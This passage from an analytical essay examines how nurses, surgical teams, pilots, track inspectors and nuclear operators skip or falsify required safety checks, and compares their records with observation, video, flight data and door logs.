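The 2018 paper reports workarounds in 66% of doses. van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, analyse the same 5,793 doses and report workarounds in 3,633 of them, or 62.7%. The 2020 paper cites the earlier one for its count and does not comment on the difference. The lower figure looks more reliable because it fits the 2018 paper's own breakdown, which attributes 36% of workarounds to procedural shortcuts such as not scanning at all, 28% to problems with scanning patients and 11% to faulty scanning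 of medicines. Dividing the 2020 counts for these categories (1,307, 1,017 and 400) by 3,633 gives the same percentages.

The link with errors is harder to interpret because 78% of the errors were omitted doses, and scanning is best at catching a wrong drug, dose or patient. A nurse who forgets a medicine or decides to leave it out has nothing to scan, so the omission may have caused the missing scan. If the observers counted some of those missing scans as workarounds, part of the association would come from recording one event twice. A rushed nurse may also skip both scans and doses, even if neither causes the other.

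A workaround can still cause an omission. Some systems prompt the nurse to record a dose as soon as she scans it, before she crushes the tablet or watches the patient swallow it. If she is then called away, the record shows a dose the patient never took, and nobody will know to offer it again. The odds ratio of 3.06 combines such cases with the others, so it does not mean eliminating workarounds would remove two thirds of the errors.

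In the 2020 paper, 85% of doses involved a workaround on shifts with six or more patients per nurse, compared with 45% on shifts with five or fewer. The adjusted odds ratio was 5.61, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.90 to 10.83. Workarounds were also more common in the evening round (94% of doses) than in the morning (54%). Neither nurses' experience nor the percentage of medicines that came with a barcode made a clear difference.

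This suggests that workload matters more than unfamiliarity with the system. But the average number of patients per nurse ranged from four in one hospital to seven in another, and each hospital used different software. The comparison between busy and quiet shifts is therefore partly a comparison between hospitals, although the analysis allowed for differences between wards and between individual nurses. Workarounds also varied irregularly across the week. They were more likely on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays than on Sundays, while the other days did not clearly differ from Sundays.

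### Does scanning help despite the workarounds?

Koppel and colleagues wrote in 2008 that nobody had clearly demonstrated that scanning reduced administration errors. The evidence has since become more favourable, though not uniform. Van der Veen (2018), in *Information technology and medication safety*, cites a review in which three studies found fewer administration errors after hospitals introduced scanning, and one found more, mainly wrong doses and wrong times. The 2020 Dutch paper cites several studies that found substantial decreases. Nurses in those hospitals presumably used workarounds too, so workarounds probably reduce the benefit of scanning without eliminating it.

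Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, also regard scanning as a well-proven way to prevent errors. They reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries, eight of which reported workarounds. Because they searched for studies of what helps or hinders scanning, that count is weak evidence of how common workarounds are. Many of the causes are ones that Koppel and colleagues also described: dead batteries, bulky equipment, damaged wristbands, and the same sound for a completed step and a wrong scan.

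In a Norwegian study described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better?*, observers watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines to 213 patients. The nurses left 29% of the medicines and 20% of the wristbands unscanned. When they had only a few medicines to give, they often left the cart outside the room, so they couldn't scan the wristband because the scanner was attached to the cart.

### When a workaround is good care

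People usually defend workarounds by saying that the patient needs something the system's designers did not foresee. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds. In their example, a nurse skips the scan because an urgent medicine cannot wait. Another nurse may decide not to wake a sleeping patient just to scan a wristband.

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, observed six wards in two Australian hospitals during 91 shifts. The fieldwork appears to date from around 2010, judging by the ethics approval number. Policy required nurses to take the computer with the medication record to the bedside. Nurses often left it outside when a patient had a resistant infection or weak immunity, because wheeling it in and out could spread disease. Some improvised by having a colleague stand at the door and read out the record while they prepared and gave the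 medicine. Others wrote the details on paper or memorised them, which are weaker checks.

Other workarounds in these wards had more to do with time and appearances. Nurses prepared medicines for several patients at once, marking the cups with bed numbers, and signed for doses before giving them. In one hospital, an alert for overdue medicines appeared next to the patient's name, where colleagues could see it, and nurses described it as a sign of personal failure. In the other, it appeared only after a nurse opened the patient's record, and nurses mostly treated it as a reminder. Some nurses marked late medicines as "delayed" to clear the alert.

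Nurses are also poorly placed to judge the risk. A nurse who skips a scan sees the benefit immediately, because the patient stays asleep or the round finishes on time. Most skipped scans do no harm, and she may never find out that a patient got the wrong medicine, so her experience will tend to make the shortcut seem safer than it is. In the Australian hospitals, nurses believed that managers quietly expected workarounds but would not support nurses after an accident, so they had little reason to discuss the risks openly.

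A workaround is easiest to defend when the required step conflicts with another protection for the patient, the nurse substitutes another check, and the record shows what she did. An override with an honest reason can meet these conditions, but scanning a copied wristband doesn't, because the computer records a bedside check that never happened. Koppel and colleagues advise hospitals to make the correct procedure easier than the workaround, and they doubt that repeating the rules or adding new ones will help. Changes to equipment and hospital policies reduced several of the workarounds they had found.

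### The second nurse

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines. Koppel and colleagues describe a workaround in which one nurse confirms another's work without looking at the medicines. In the Australian wards, both nurses sometimes signed during preparation and only one went to the bedside.

The most detailed observation of these checks comes from a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and recorded whether each double-check was independent or primed. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared what the child received with the medication chart. Errors included departures from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, but not errors of timing.

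Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses and included a flow chart of each nurse's role. The nurses performed 36 independent checks (1.0%) and 3,296 primed ones (92.5%). For the other 231 doses (6.5%), they left the check incomplete or skipped it. A hospital that counted signatures could report over 90% compliance, even though nurses followed the policy for only 1% of these doses.

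The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100 administrations, and the others had 71. After adjustment, the odds ratio for an error was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Double-checking made no clear difference to the potential severity of errors either. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, excluding the time the first nurse spent looking for her. The researchers estimated that this used about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital and cost about A$2.7 million a year.

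The checks may still have reduced errors, since the interval includes a drop of about a third in the odds of an error as well as a rise of about a fifth. The comparison group was also small and may have been unusual. If nurses skipped the check mostly for doses they considered safe, the comparison would understate any benefit. The mandatory group had only 36 independent checks, too few to test the procedure that the policy required.

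Double-checking was optional for another 1,577 doses, including creams, vitamins and inhaled medicines, and nurses did it for 416 of them. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the lower error rate.

The researchers suggest that a check may be more useful when nurses judge for themselves when to ask for help. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits the idea that uncertainty prompted the request. A colleague who hears "I'm not sure about this dose" knows what to check and has a reason to check it. The effort models in the previous section also predict more careful checking when the reviewer has a reason to expect an error.

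But nurses were also more likely to ask for help when they were not doing two things at once, and an unhurried nurse may make fewer errors with or without a colleague. The analysis adjusted for multitasking and other recorded characteristics, but could not adjust for how careful a nurse was being at that moment. Nurses may also have asked for help with the doses they found hardest, in which case the true benefit would be larger than measured.

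The difference between the two results may also be due to chance. Dividing 0.71 by 0.89 gives about 0.80, so optional checks looked about 20% better than mandatory ones. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two groups as separate samples, gives a range of about 0.5 to 1.2 for that ratio, which includes no difference. Optional checks may be more effective, but these data do not establish it. A trial could test this by providing a second check for a random half of the doses for which nurses request one.

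Other observational evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found only three of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. A cancer centre in Singapore made the checks optional after failing to make them independent. It then recorded four errors a year, down from six to eight. But those figures came from incident reports, which depend on what staff choose to report. Debono and colleagues' 2013 review of workarounds includes a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining them.

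### What pairs of nurses catch when researchers plant the errors

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks in a simulated case. Seven of the 21 double-check pairs (33%) caught the planted errors, compared with 2 of the 22 single-check pairs (9%).

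ECRI's *Independent double checks*, which defends selective double-checking, gives the same percentages for a dosing error in its summary of the trial. It reports a much better result for a wrong vial, which 54% of the single-check group and 100% of the double-check group caught. Comparing a name on a vial with a name on an order is probably easier than noticing a wrong dose, and a second nurse cannot help much with an error that neither nurse knows how to find. The pairs' behaviour also mattered. In some pairs, the second nurse reassured a colleague whose doubts were justified, or hurried her along. Four of the 22 single-check pairs double-checked anyway.

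The instructions on a checklist can greatly affect how many errors nurses catch. ECRI also describes a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for wrong-patient errors. Nurses detected 80% of the errors when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers, and 15% when it did not.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a trial in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations. Every pair used both single checks and independent double-checks, in random order. Independent double-checks caught 77.7% of the planted errors and single checks caught 66.3%. If two nurses each caught 66.3% and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 89%. The second check therefore added only about half the gain expected from unrelated misses, even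 though the procedure required the nurses to check independently.

The gain came entirely from nurses with at least five years' experience, who caught 82.5% of errors with independent double-checks and 63.2% with single checks. Early-career nurses caught 67.0% with double-checks and 73.0% with single checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which is evidence of the social shirking that Sagan warns about. Double-checking added about five minutes for each set of medicines.

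These detection rates are probably higher than the same nurses would achieve on an ordinary shift. The simulation gave nurses 640 chances to detect an error in 1,160 doses, so they found errors often enough to have a reason to keep looking. They also had no ward full of patients waiting. The trial shows that an independent second check can help experienced nurses, but the nurses observed in Sydney rarely performed one, even when the policy spelled out how.

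### What observers miss

The Sydney observers could count only visible checking steps, so they could not tell whether a nurse who looked at a label had read it. Their definition of a double-check left out checks of the child's identity. The reviewer used the medication chart as the standard, so a dose that followed a mistaken prescription would usually have counted as correct. Observation stopped at 10 p.m., so the study did not cover the night.

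The definition of a workaround also depends on local rules. The Dutch observers compared what they saw with each hospital's own procedures, so the same act could be a workaround in one hospital and accepted practice in another. Koppel and colleagues point out that some shortcuts may have become official "best practices". If so, their study would not have counted them.

People also behave differently when someone is watching. One nurse in the Norwegian study admitted that she had used the scanner during the observation but did not use it regularly. The Dutch researchers tried to limit the problem by not telling nurses exactly what they were recording, and cite evidence that the effect of observation is small. The Sydney observers spent weeks on the wards beforehand so nurses would get used to them. Any remaining effect probably makes workarounds look rarer than they are. Interviews may understate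 them further, because some of the Australian nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds that observers routinely saw.

Being watched should mainly change behaviour that nurses know to be wrong. The nurses in Sydney knew observers were recording their checks, and they still told each other the answers in more than nine out of ten checks. They may not have read the policy closely, or they may have thought a double-check was done this way. Either way, they would have seen no reason to hide it, and more supervision would not have made the checks independent unless someone also explained the problem.

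## Surgical checklists: what was recorded and what was done

Some hospitals have filmed operations for which staff also filled in the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, so researchers can directly compare what was recorded with what was done. They have also tried to measure the checklist's effect on deaths across whole health systems, which they have rarely done for other mandatory review steps.

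### Three pauses

The WHO introduced the checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team should go through aloud at three points.

At the sign-in, before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and a member of the anaesthesia staff confirm the patient's identity, consent, procedure and site. They also check for allergies, likely breathing difficulties and the risk of heavy bleeding, and check that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. At the time-out, just before the first incision, everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each mention what could go wrong, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display. At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the theatre, a nurse reads out the name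 of the procedure, confirms the needle, sponge and instrument counts and the specimen labels, and asks about faulty equipment. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). They compared 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, but the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% could have been due to chance.

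Besides receiving the checklist, each hospital learned where its existing practice was weak, adapted the checklist to its own routine and trained its staff, and the lead researchers visited every site. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes over the same months may also have contributed to the results.

The researchers also tracked six safety measures, including timely antibiotics and a final sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so even in the study that made the checklist famous, more than four in ten patients still missed at least one. The team could not measure how often staff did the introductions and briefings.

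### Ontario's natural experiment

Health authorities acted quickly on these results. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks, and Ontario required hospitals to publish their checklist compliance from July 2010. David Urbach, a surgeon in Toronto, and his colleagues asked every acute-care hospital in the province when it had adopted a checklist. In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), they used administrative records to compare patients in the three months before and after that date.

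The 101 hospitals performed 109,341 procedures before adoption and 106,370 after it. The adjusted risk of death in hospital or within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% to 100% of operations, according to *Safe surgery checklists*, a Healthy Debate article on the Canadian experience.

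The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The interval rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study, but not a fall of a fifth, which would save about 14 lives in every 10,000 operations. Urbach's team also pointed out that no single hospital had a significant fall in deaths, but this adds little. The average hospital performed about 1,080 operations in each period and would have had about eight deaths, so even a drop to four could easily have been chance.

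The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that Ontario's hospitals had probably not used the checklist as they claimed. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* reprints the core of his argument, which is that complications fall when staff do what the items call for, not when they just tick them. If a hospital requires a checklist, he argued, the person in charge of the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked, because "gaming is universal". He also noted that 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist used a standard version unchanged, which suggested to him that their teams had never worked on it together. Other critics thought three months was too short, wanted more high-risk operations in the sample, and doubted that administrative records captured complications reliably.

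Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, replied that they had used the same methods as studies that found large benefits. They thought critics had been too quick to blame Ontario's hospitals and had hardly considered that the checklist itself might do little. Hospitals there had long required staff to mark the surgical site and verify the patient's identity. Earlier estimates also suggested that perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths.

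They also raised a problem that affects much of this research. Teams tend to skip the checklist with emergency patients, who are more likely to die, so a study that compares operations with completed checklists to earlier operations will make the checklist look better than it is. The same bias may affect studies that link a well-performed checklist to better patient outcomes.

Leape and Urbach may both be right. If staff ticked the boxes without having the conversations, the Ontario study is weak evidence of what the conversations can achieve. It is still a fair test of what happened when a ministry required the checklist and relied on hospitals' own reports that they were using it. Leape's explanation was a reasonable guess, but he had no observations from Ontario's operating theatres to support it.

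Urbach and colleagues called for proper trials, including designs in which departments start using a checklist at different times. In 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues published such a trial, in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary statewide checklist programme. Their 30-day death rate after inpatient surgery fell from about 3.4% in 2010 to 2.8% in 2013, while the rate in the state's other hospitals rose from 3.5% to 3.7%. Hospitals that volunteer for a long programme and finish it probably differ from the rest in other ways too. Researchers also linked a national programme in Scotland that included the checklist to fewer surgical deaths.

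Based on these results, the checklist probably helps when hospitals put work into introducing it, but the size of the benefit is less certain.

### What the cameras recorded

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared checklist records with audio and video from a system called the OR Black Box for 45 gynaecological operations in one theatre at a Copenhagen hospital. The circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, ticked off the hospital's 28-item version of the checklist in the electronic record, the only place it appeared. Reviewers who watched the videos judged that teams had completed 47% of the items on average, but the average in the records was 89%.

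These two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The reviewers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage, whereas the nurse might tick it because she knew that someone had done the task. Individual items show how much this matters:

| Item | Said aloud at the right stage | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at time-out | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Team introductions, at time-out | 3 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
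| Patient's position, at time-out | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Pulse oximeter working, at sign-in | 1 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Needle, instrument and sponge counts, at sign-out | 15 of 36 | 42 of 42 |

For the oximeter, the gap makes practice look worse than it was, because staff had checked the device without announcing it. When teams mentioned the patient's position, they usually did so before the anaesthetic, too early to count as part of the time-out. Teams counted needles, instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound. An early count protects the patient less, since a sponge may be misplaced afterwards, but those ticks still record a count that took place.

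The introductions are harder to explain away, because they have to be spoken. The records show them in 40 more operations than the videos do. Some colleagues presumably already knew one another and saw no point in introductions, but an accurate record would then have left the item blank. The records also omitted checks that were done. At sign-in, every team confirmed the patient's identity aloud, but the nurse ticked the item in only 39 of 45 operations.

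So 47% underestimates the checks that staff carried out, and 89% greatly overestimates what the team discussed. Half of the time-outs lasted 42 seconds or less, for eight items.

The records and the video nearly agreed on which stages were completed. Both showed a sign-in and a time-out in every operation, while the records showed a sign-out in 42 operations and the video in 36. A hospital that counted only completed stages would have reported almost accurate figures but missed that people introduced themselves in one operation out of fifteen.

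The sample was small, with 45 daytime operations in one theatre, and staff knew about the recording, though they had probably got used to it because the system had been running for nearly a year. A larger Belgian study, *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026), found almost the same gap in the time-out for 212 endovascular procedures, in which surgeons repair blood vessels from the inside. Teams reported completing an average of 95.5% of the items, but reviewers who watched the videos found an average of 46.8% completed. Observed completion was lower than reported completion for nearly every item except the patient's name.

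More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out, and less likely to complete it thoroughly when they did. This is discouraging for hospitals that rely on senior staff to set the example. It also fits the effort models, since a surgeon who has done a procedure hundreds of times without a mix-up has learned to expect none. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the Belgian study, Turley and Brindle (2026) note that teams completed fewer items with an electronic checklist than with a paper one. Ratings of their communication, attitude and engagement were similar with both.

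In-person observation gives a similar but more uneven picture. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) covers 294 operations in five British hospitals, where the checklist was mandatory. Teams attempted a time-out in 87.4% of operations and communicated all the information in 54.9% of those. The second measure is stricter than the Danish one because one missing item counts as a failure. Attempt rates ranged from 42% to 100% between hospitals but did not differ clearly between surgical specialties, which suggests that the hospital mattered more than the type of surgery.

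The sign-out is the weakest stage almost everywhere. The British teams attempted it in 8.8% of operations. *Remote assessment of real world surgical safety checklist performance* covers 7,243 recorded operations at seven North American centres, of which 98.4% had a time-out and 62.3% had the final debrief. Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, found sign-outs in 22% of the operations they observed in Basel, and traced the shortfall to key people who were busy or had already left. This looks like what the British safety regulator calls a situational violation. The rule requires everyone to come back together for one conversation, but by the end of an operation the surgeon may be dictating notes or preparing for the next patient.

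Some hospitals complete the checklist well. *No signs of check-list fatigue* reports that teams at three hospitals covered about 95% of the mandatory items on average in 356 observed time-outs, with hospital averages of 99%, 94% and 90%. By contrast, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that in 854 observed operations at ten hospitals, teams reviewed the pre-anaesthetic items for fewer than half of the patients. Three of these hospitals completed that stage at most 5% of the time, while two reviewed at least some of its items more than 90% of the time.

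### When the surgeon reads out the wrong details

A team can read every item aloud and still miss an error. Two surgeons at a German children's surgery department made deliberate mistakes during the time-out to test how often this happens.

Over 16 months the department carried out 1,800 operations. In 120 of them, chosen at random, the surgeon gave a false detail, such as the wrong name, birth date, sex, allergy, procedure or side of the body. The surgeon might say that a boy awaiting a hernia repair was having an operation on a testicle, or that a ten-year-old was five or fifteen. The parents had consented, but the rest of the team did not know about the experiment. If nobody objected by the end of the doctors' part of the checklist, the surgeon corrected the mistake.

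Somebody objected in 65 of the 120 operations (54%), while the surgeons had expected objections in more than 90%. All 120 time-outs included every required element, so the department would have received a perfect score in a compliance audit.

Of the errors that teams raised, anaesthetists raised 64% (about 42), nurses 28% (about 18), surgical trainees 6% (about 4) and medical students 1% (about 1). Teams noticed the wrong sex 77% of the time but the wrong age only 30% of the time, perhaps because the false ages were often plausible for the child.

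The experiment could not separate people who missed an error from people who noticed it and kept quiet, because nobody asked them afterwards. The surgeons suspected that rank played a part, since trainees and students would have had to contradict their own senior doctor. Another explanation is that the anaesthetist has usually already looked up the child's age, weight and allergies to work out doses, and can compare them with what the surgeon reads out. A student who has just come into the room may know only what the surgeon says, with nothing to check it against. This resembles the difference between independent and primed double-checks on the wards.

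The 54% may be too low, because the surgeon corrected the errors early and some colleagues might have objected later. It may also be too high for other theatres, because a colleague who hears several slips from the same surgeon in a year may start listening more closely. Baggage screeners routinely face planted errors like these.

Surgical teams can complete a check without catching the error it is meant to catch. *CORESS Feedback*, a set of reports from a British confidential reporting system for surgery, describes a four-year-old girl who came in for repair of a hernia at her navel. She was upset, and a trainee surgeon drew a smiley face on her upper abdomen to calm her, which also served as the site mark. Staff checked her in without inspecting the mark, and the team did the time-out before the surgeon had scrubbed in. The trainee then made the incision at the smiley face. The consultant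 arrived just afterwards, noticed the error and performed the correct operation.

### What public reporting adds and what it distorts

Ontario's mandate brought the checklist to hospitals that might otherwise have ignored it. Requiring hospitals to publish their compliance gets managers' attention and probably makes it easier for a nurse to interrupt a surgeon who wants to start. Most of the observed hospitals had high rates of time-outs, which suggests that rules can get teams to pause before the incision.

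Ontario's published figure is much less useful. It is the percentage of operations in which staff used the three-stage checklist. A coordinator in the theatre, often the circulating nurse, decides whether the team completed it. In the first half of 2013, almost all of the province's 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%, and the lowest reported 91.6%. With so little variation, the figure cannot identify the hospitals that need help, and it leaves no room to show improvement.

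It also penalises accuracy, because a hospital that sent observers into its theatres and published what they saw would have appeared to be by far the worst in the province, even if its practice was typical. The coordinator who reports compliance has a similar problem. Turley and Brindle note that this person belongs to the team and may be under outside pressure to report good results. Marking a checklist incomplete means reporting one's own colleagues, and perhaps starting an argument with a surgeon, over an item that almost certainly made no difference that day. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this outcome.

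Pressure from managers can improve checklist forms without showing whether the checks themselves improved. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues, 2025) describes a Croatian hospital where the director wrote to staff about the checklist, quality managers met department heads, and an internal audit then reviewed the forms with them. The average completeness of the forms rose from 78.3% to 94.7%. The hospital's procedure, citing a national law on health records, makes the coordinator personally accountable for the form, and every question can be answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Nobody watched the operations, so the improvement could reflect better checks, better paperwork or both.

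Other efforts directly observed what teams did. Jain and O'Leary report a programme that trained operating teams, made named members responsible for particular items and provided a memory aid. Observed completion of items rose from under 30% in 45 operations to 77% in 59 later ones. There was no control group, and newly trained staff may perform well for observers.

Alberta took this approach across the province. Hospitals there also reported nearly 100% adoption soon after introducing the checklist, but an observational audit found that teams had completed it properly in 41% of procedures. The health authority then repeated the audits every month and sent each hospital its own results. It also collected "good catches", cases in which teams found something they had missed, such as an allergy, by using the checklist, and used them to persuade sceptical staff. By 2014 the audited rate was above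 90%.

The 41% lends some support to Leape's suspicion about Ontario, since it came from another Canadian province whose reports had looked just as good. The later improvement is harder to interpret, because teams may have performed better on audit days and Healthy Debate found no published results on whether patients fared better. John Kortbeek, who co-chaired the network of surgeons that led the programme, said that the Calgary area had had four wrong-site operations a year for three years, and none since it introduced the checklist in 2011. The drop is large, but Calgary hospitals may also have changed other practices in response to those mistakes.

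## Inspection and maintenance sign-offs compared with machine records

Everyone in an operating theatre can hear whether anyone reads out the checklist, but a worker who checks a pump room in a power plant at night usually works alone. Managers learn about the visit only from the log. If the worker stays in the control room and writes "satisfactory", the entry looks the same as an honest one.

False entries of this kind also tend to look right later, because most equipment is in good order most of the time. An operator who always writes "satisfactory" without going near the pump will nearly always be right. As long as he is, neither reading the log nor auditing it for blank boxes will expose him. Pencil-whipping stays hidden until somebody compares the signature with evidence the signer didn't produce, such as a door-lock record, flight recorder data or a fresh measurement.

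### The Gulfstream at Bedford

On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, killing the two pilots, a flight attendant and four passengers. The pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still so that wind doesn't damage them while the aircraft is parked. Before takeoff, pilots are supposed to move the controls through their full range, which would have shown this crew that the surfaces were locked.

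The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found from the aircraft's quick access recorder that the same pilots had not done a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. In a later safety alert, the NTSB called the omission intentional and habitual. Gulfstream had fitted an interlock meant to keep the throttle levers almost closed while the gust lock was on, but it did not stop this crew from starting a takeoff.

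*Gulfstream crew attempted fatal takeoff with controls locked* (2015), from the American pilots' association AOPA, quotes the NTSB on the crew's "long-term pattern of non-compliance". Pilots don't normally sign for a control check, so the crew didn't falsify a form. Their passengers assumed that pilots who took off had done what the manufacturer required. The flight recorder had been collecting evidence to the contrary flight after flight, but apparently nobody read it for this purpose until after the crash.

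The NTSB then asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out whether other crews did the same. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. A check counted as complete only if the data showed every required control surface moving fully in both directions, allowing for sensor error. Crews did only a partial check before 15.62% of flights and no valid check before 2.03%, so 25,381 flights (17.66%) took off without a complete check.

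The crash, which killed seven people because of a skipped check, was widely reported in the industry but barely changed crews' behaviour. In the association's data, the share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% afterwards, but was back at 2.03% by December 2015. The rate of partial checks did not change significantly. The overall rate of incomplete checks was 17.66% up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it. Three months is a short period, but crews had known about the missing check since the preliminary report in June 2014.

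The sample probably overstates how often business aviation crews do the check. Only operators that monitor their flight data could contribute, and NBAA puts these at 1% of the total. Crews who know their data may be reviewed have more reason to do the check, and operators who pay for monitoring are probably more careful in other ways. But some of the partial checks may not be due to carelessness, since the project team found that manufacturers describe the check differently for different models.

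### Fifteen bad ties on the Washington Metro

On July 29, 2016, a Silver Line train carrying 63 passengers derailed near East Falls Church station in Virginia, and three passengers reported injuries (Progressive Railroading, 2016). The train was crossing an interlocking, a group of switches and crossovers that lets trains change tracks. The wooden crossties meant to hold the rails in place had rotted, and the rails had spread to 59 inches apart. Metro's standards required it to close any track wider than 57¼ inches (WTOP, *NTSB releases cause of July Metro train derailment*, 2016).

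Metro's standards called for inspectors to check crossovers twice a week, according to NBC Washington, and they also filed a monthly report on each switch. Every monthly report on this crossover from January 2015 to July 2016 listed "15 deteriorating ties". After the derailment, the NTSB found that 16 of the 18 ties in that stretch failed to meet the standards.

The repeated note is weak evidence of copying, because the fifteen rotten ties would stay rotten until someone replaced them, and an honest inspector might have written much the same thing each month. The repeated measurements are stronger evidence, because passing trains shift the rails slightly, so the width and angle of the track should vary from month to month. WTOP's *Metro track inspectors copied old reports at site of derailment* (2016) cites interview transcripts in which Robert Davis, a Metro safety officer, said that inspectors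 appeared to have copied the same figures from as far back as 2011.

Metro had a vehicle that measured track automatically, but it promised to include crossovers in the vehicle's regular runs only after the derailment. Investigators therefore had no machine record from this spot to compare with the inspectors' figures. The inspectors were caught because their numbers never changed.

Metro had 19 consecutive monthly warnings about the ties on file, and one inspector thought the 15 ties might be the same ones he had reported five years earlier. The Federal Transit Administration, which was then overseeing Metro's safety, had examined track inspection in the spring of 2016. Its *Track Integrity Investigation* (2016) concludes that Metro did not give inspectors enough time to cover their territories properly, and that neither inspectors nor supervisors understood the manual well enough to judge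 when a defect called for slower trains. The agency had also urged Metro to repair the track between East Falls Church and Ballston early. Metro put off work on the interlocking because it needed the crossover to route trains around repairs elsewhere.

That December, Metro's general manager, Paul Wiedefeld, announced that an internal review of three years of reports had found that some employees had falsified inspection records. *GM/CEO statement before Metro Board Safety Committee* (Wiedefeld, 2016) listed completed or pending discipline against 28 people, nearly half of the track inspection department. Metro had already fired four inspectors and two supervisors and demoted two more senior managers. The police made no arrests.

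WMSC's *Track Inspection, East Falls Church interlocking* (2026) describes an inspection of the same interlocking ten years later. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), the outside body that now oversees Metro's safety, walked the track on July 23, 2026, following a derailment on July 4. Such walks give the commission its own measurements to compare with Metro's. But the commission had told Metro's track director that it was coming, so the visit could provide little evidence of how Metro's inspectors work on an ordinary day.

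### Nuclear plant rounds and door logs

Operators at nuclear plants walk regular rounds to read gauges and look for leaks, overheating and other early signs of trouble. Many of the doors on their routes open with a computerised card. The security department uses the card system to control access, but it also records where each operator went.

On March 1, 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared operators' logs with the door computer's records. An operator had logged "SAT", for satisfactory, in areas that the computer showed he had not entered. The company set up a review team, which found more discrepancies, some involving licensed operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), a notice to the whole industry, describes this case and the checks that followed at other plants. Millstone in Connecticut found several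 operators who had logged rounds they had not completed. Oyster Creek in New Jersey found others through random comparisons. At Haddam Neck, also in Connecticut, random checks had found nothing by the time the notice came out.

The NRC then had its inspectors examine the issue at plants across the country. In October 1993 it reported in *Verification of Plant Records* that about 30 sites had at least one discrepancy between door records and logs. The country had roughly 70 nuclear plant sites at the time, so the problem was common. But the figure does not show how many rounds operators skipped, because a site with one false entry counted the same as a site with a hundred. The companies also checked samples of different sizes, and some expanded theirs after finding a first discrepancy. Plants with few card-controlled doors were less likely to find discrepancies.

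The NRC issued violation notices to these companies but did not fine them, because they had found the violations themselves, or through audits after the 1992 notice, and had already disciplined the people involved (NRC 1993). This leniency gave managers a reason to look for violations. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that managers will avoid measuring whether a required procedure works, and fining companies for every violation they admit would make this avoidance worse.

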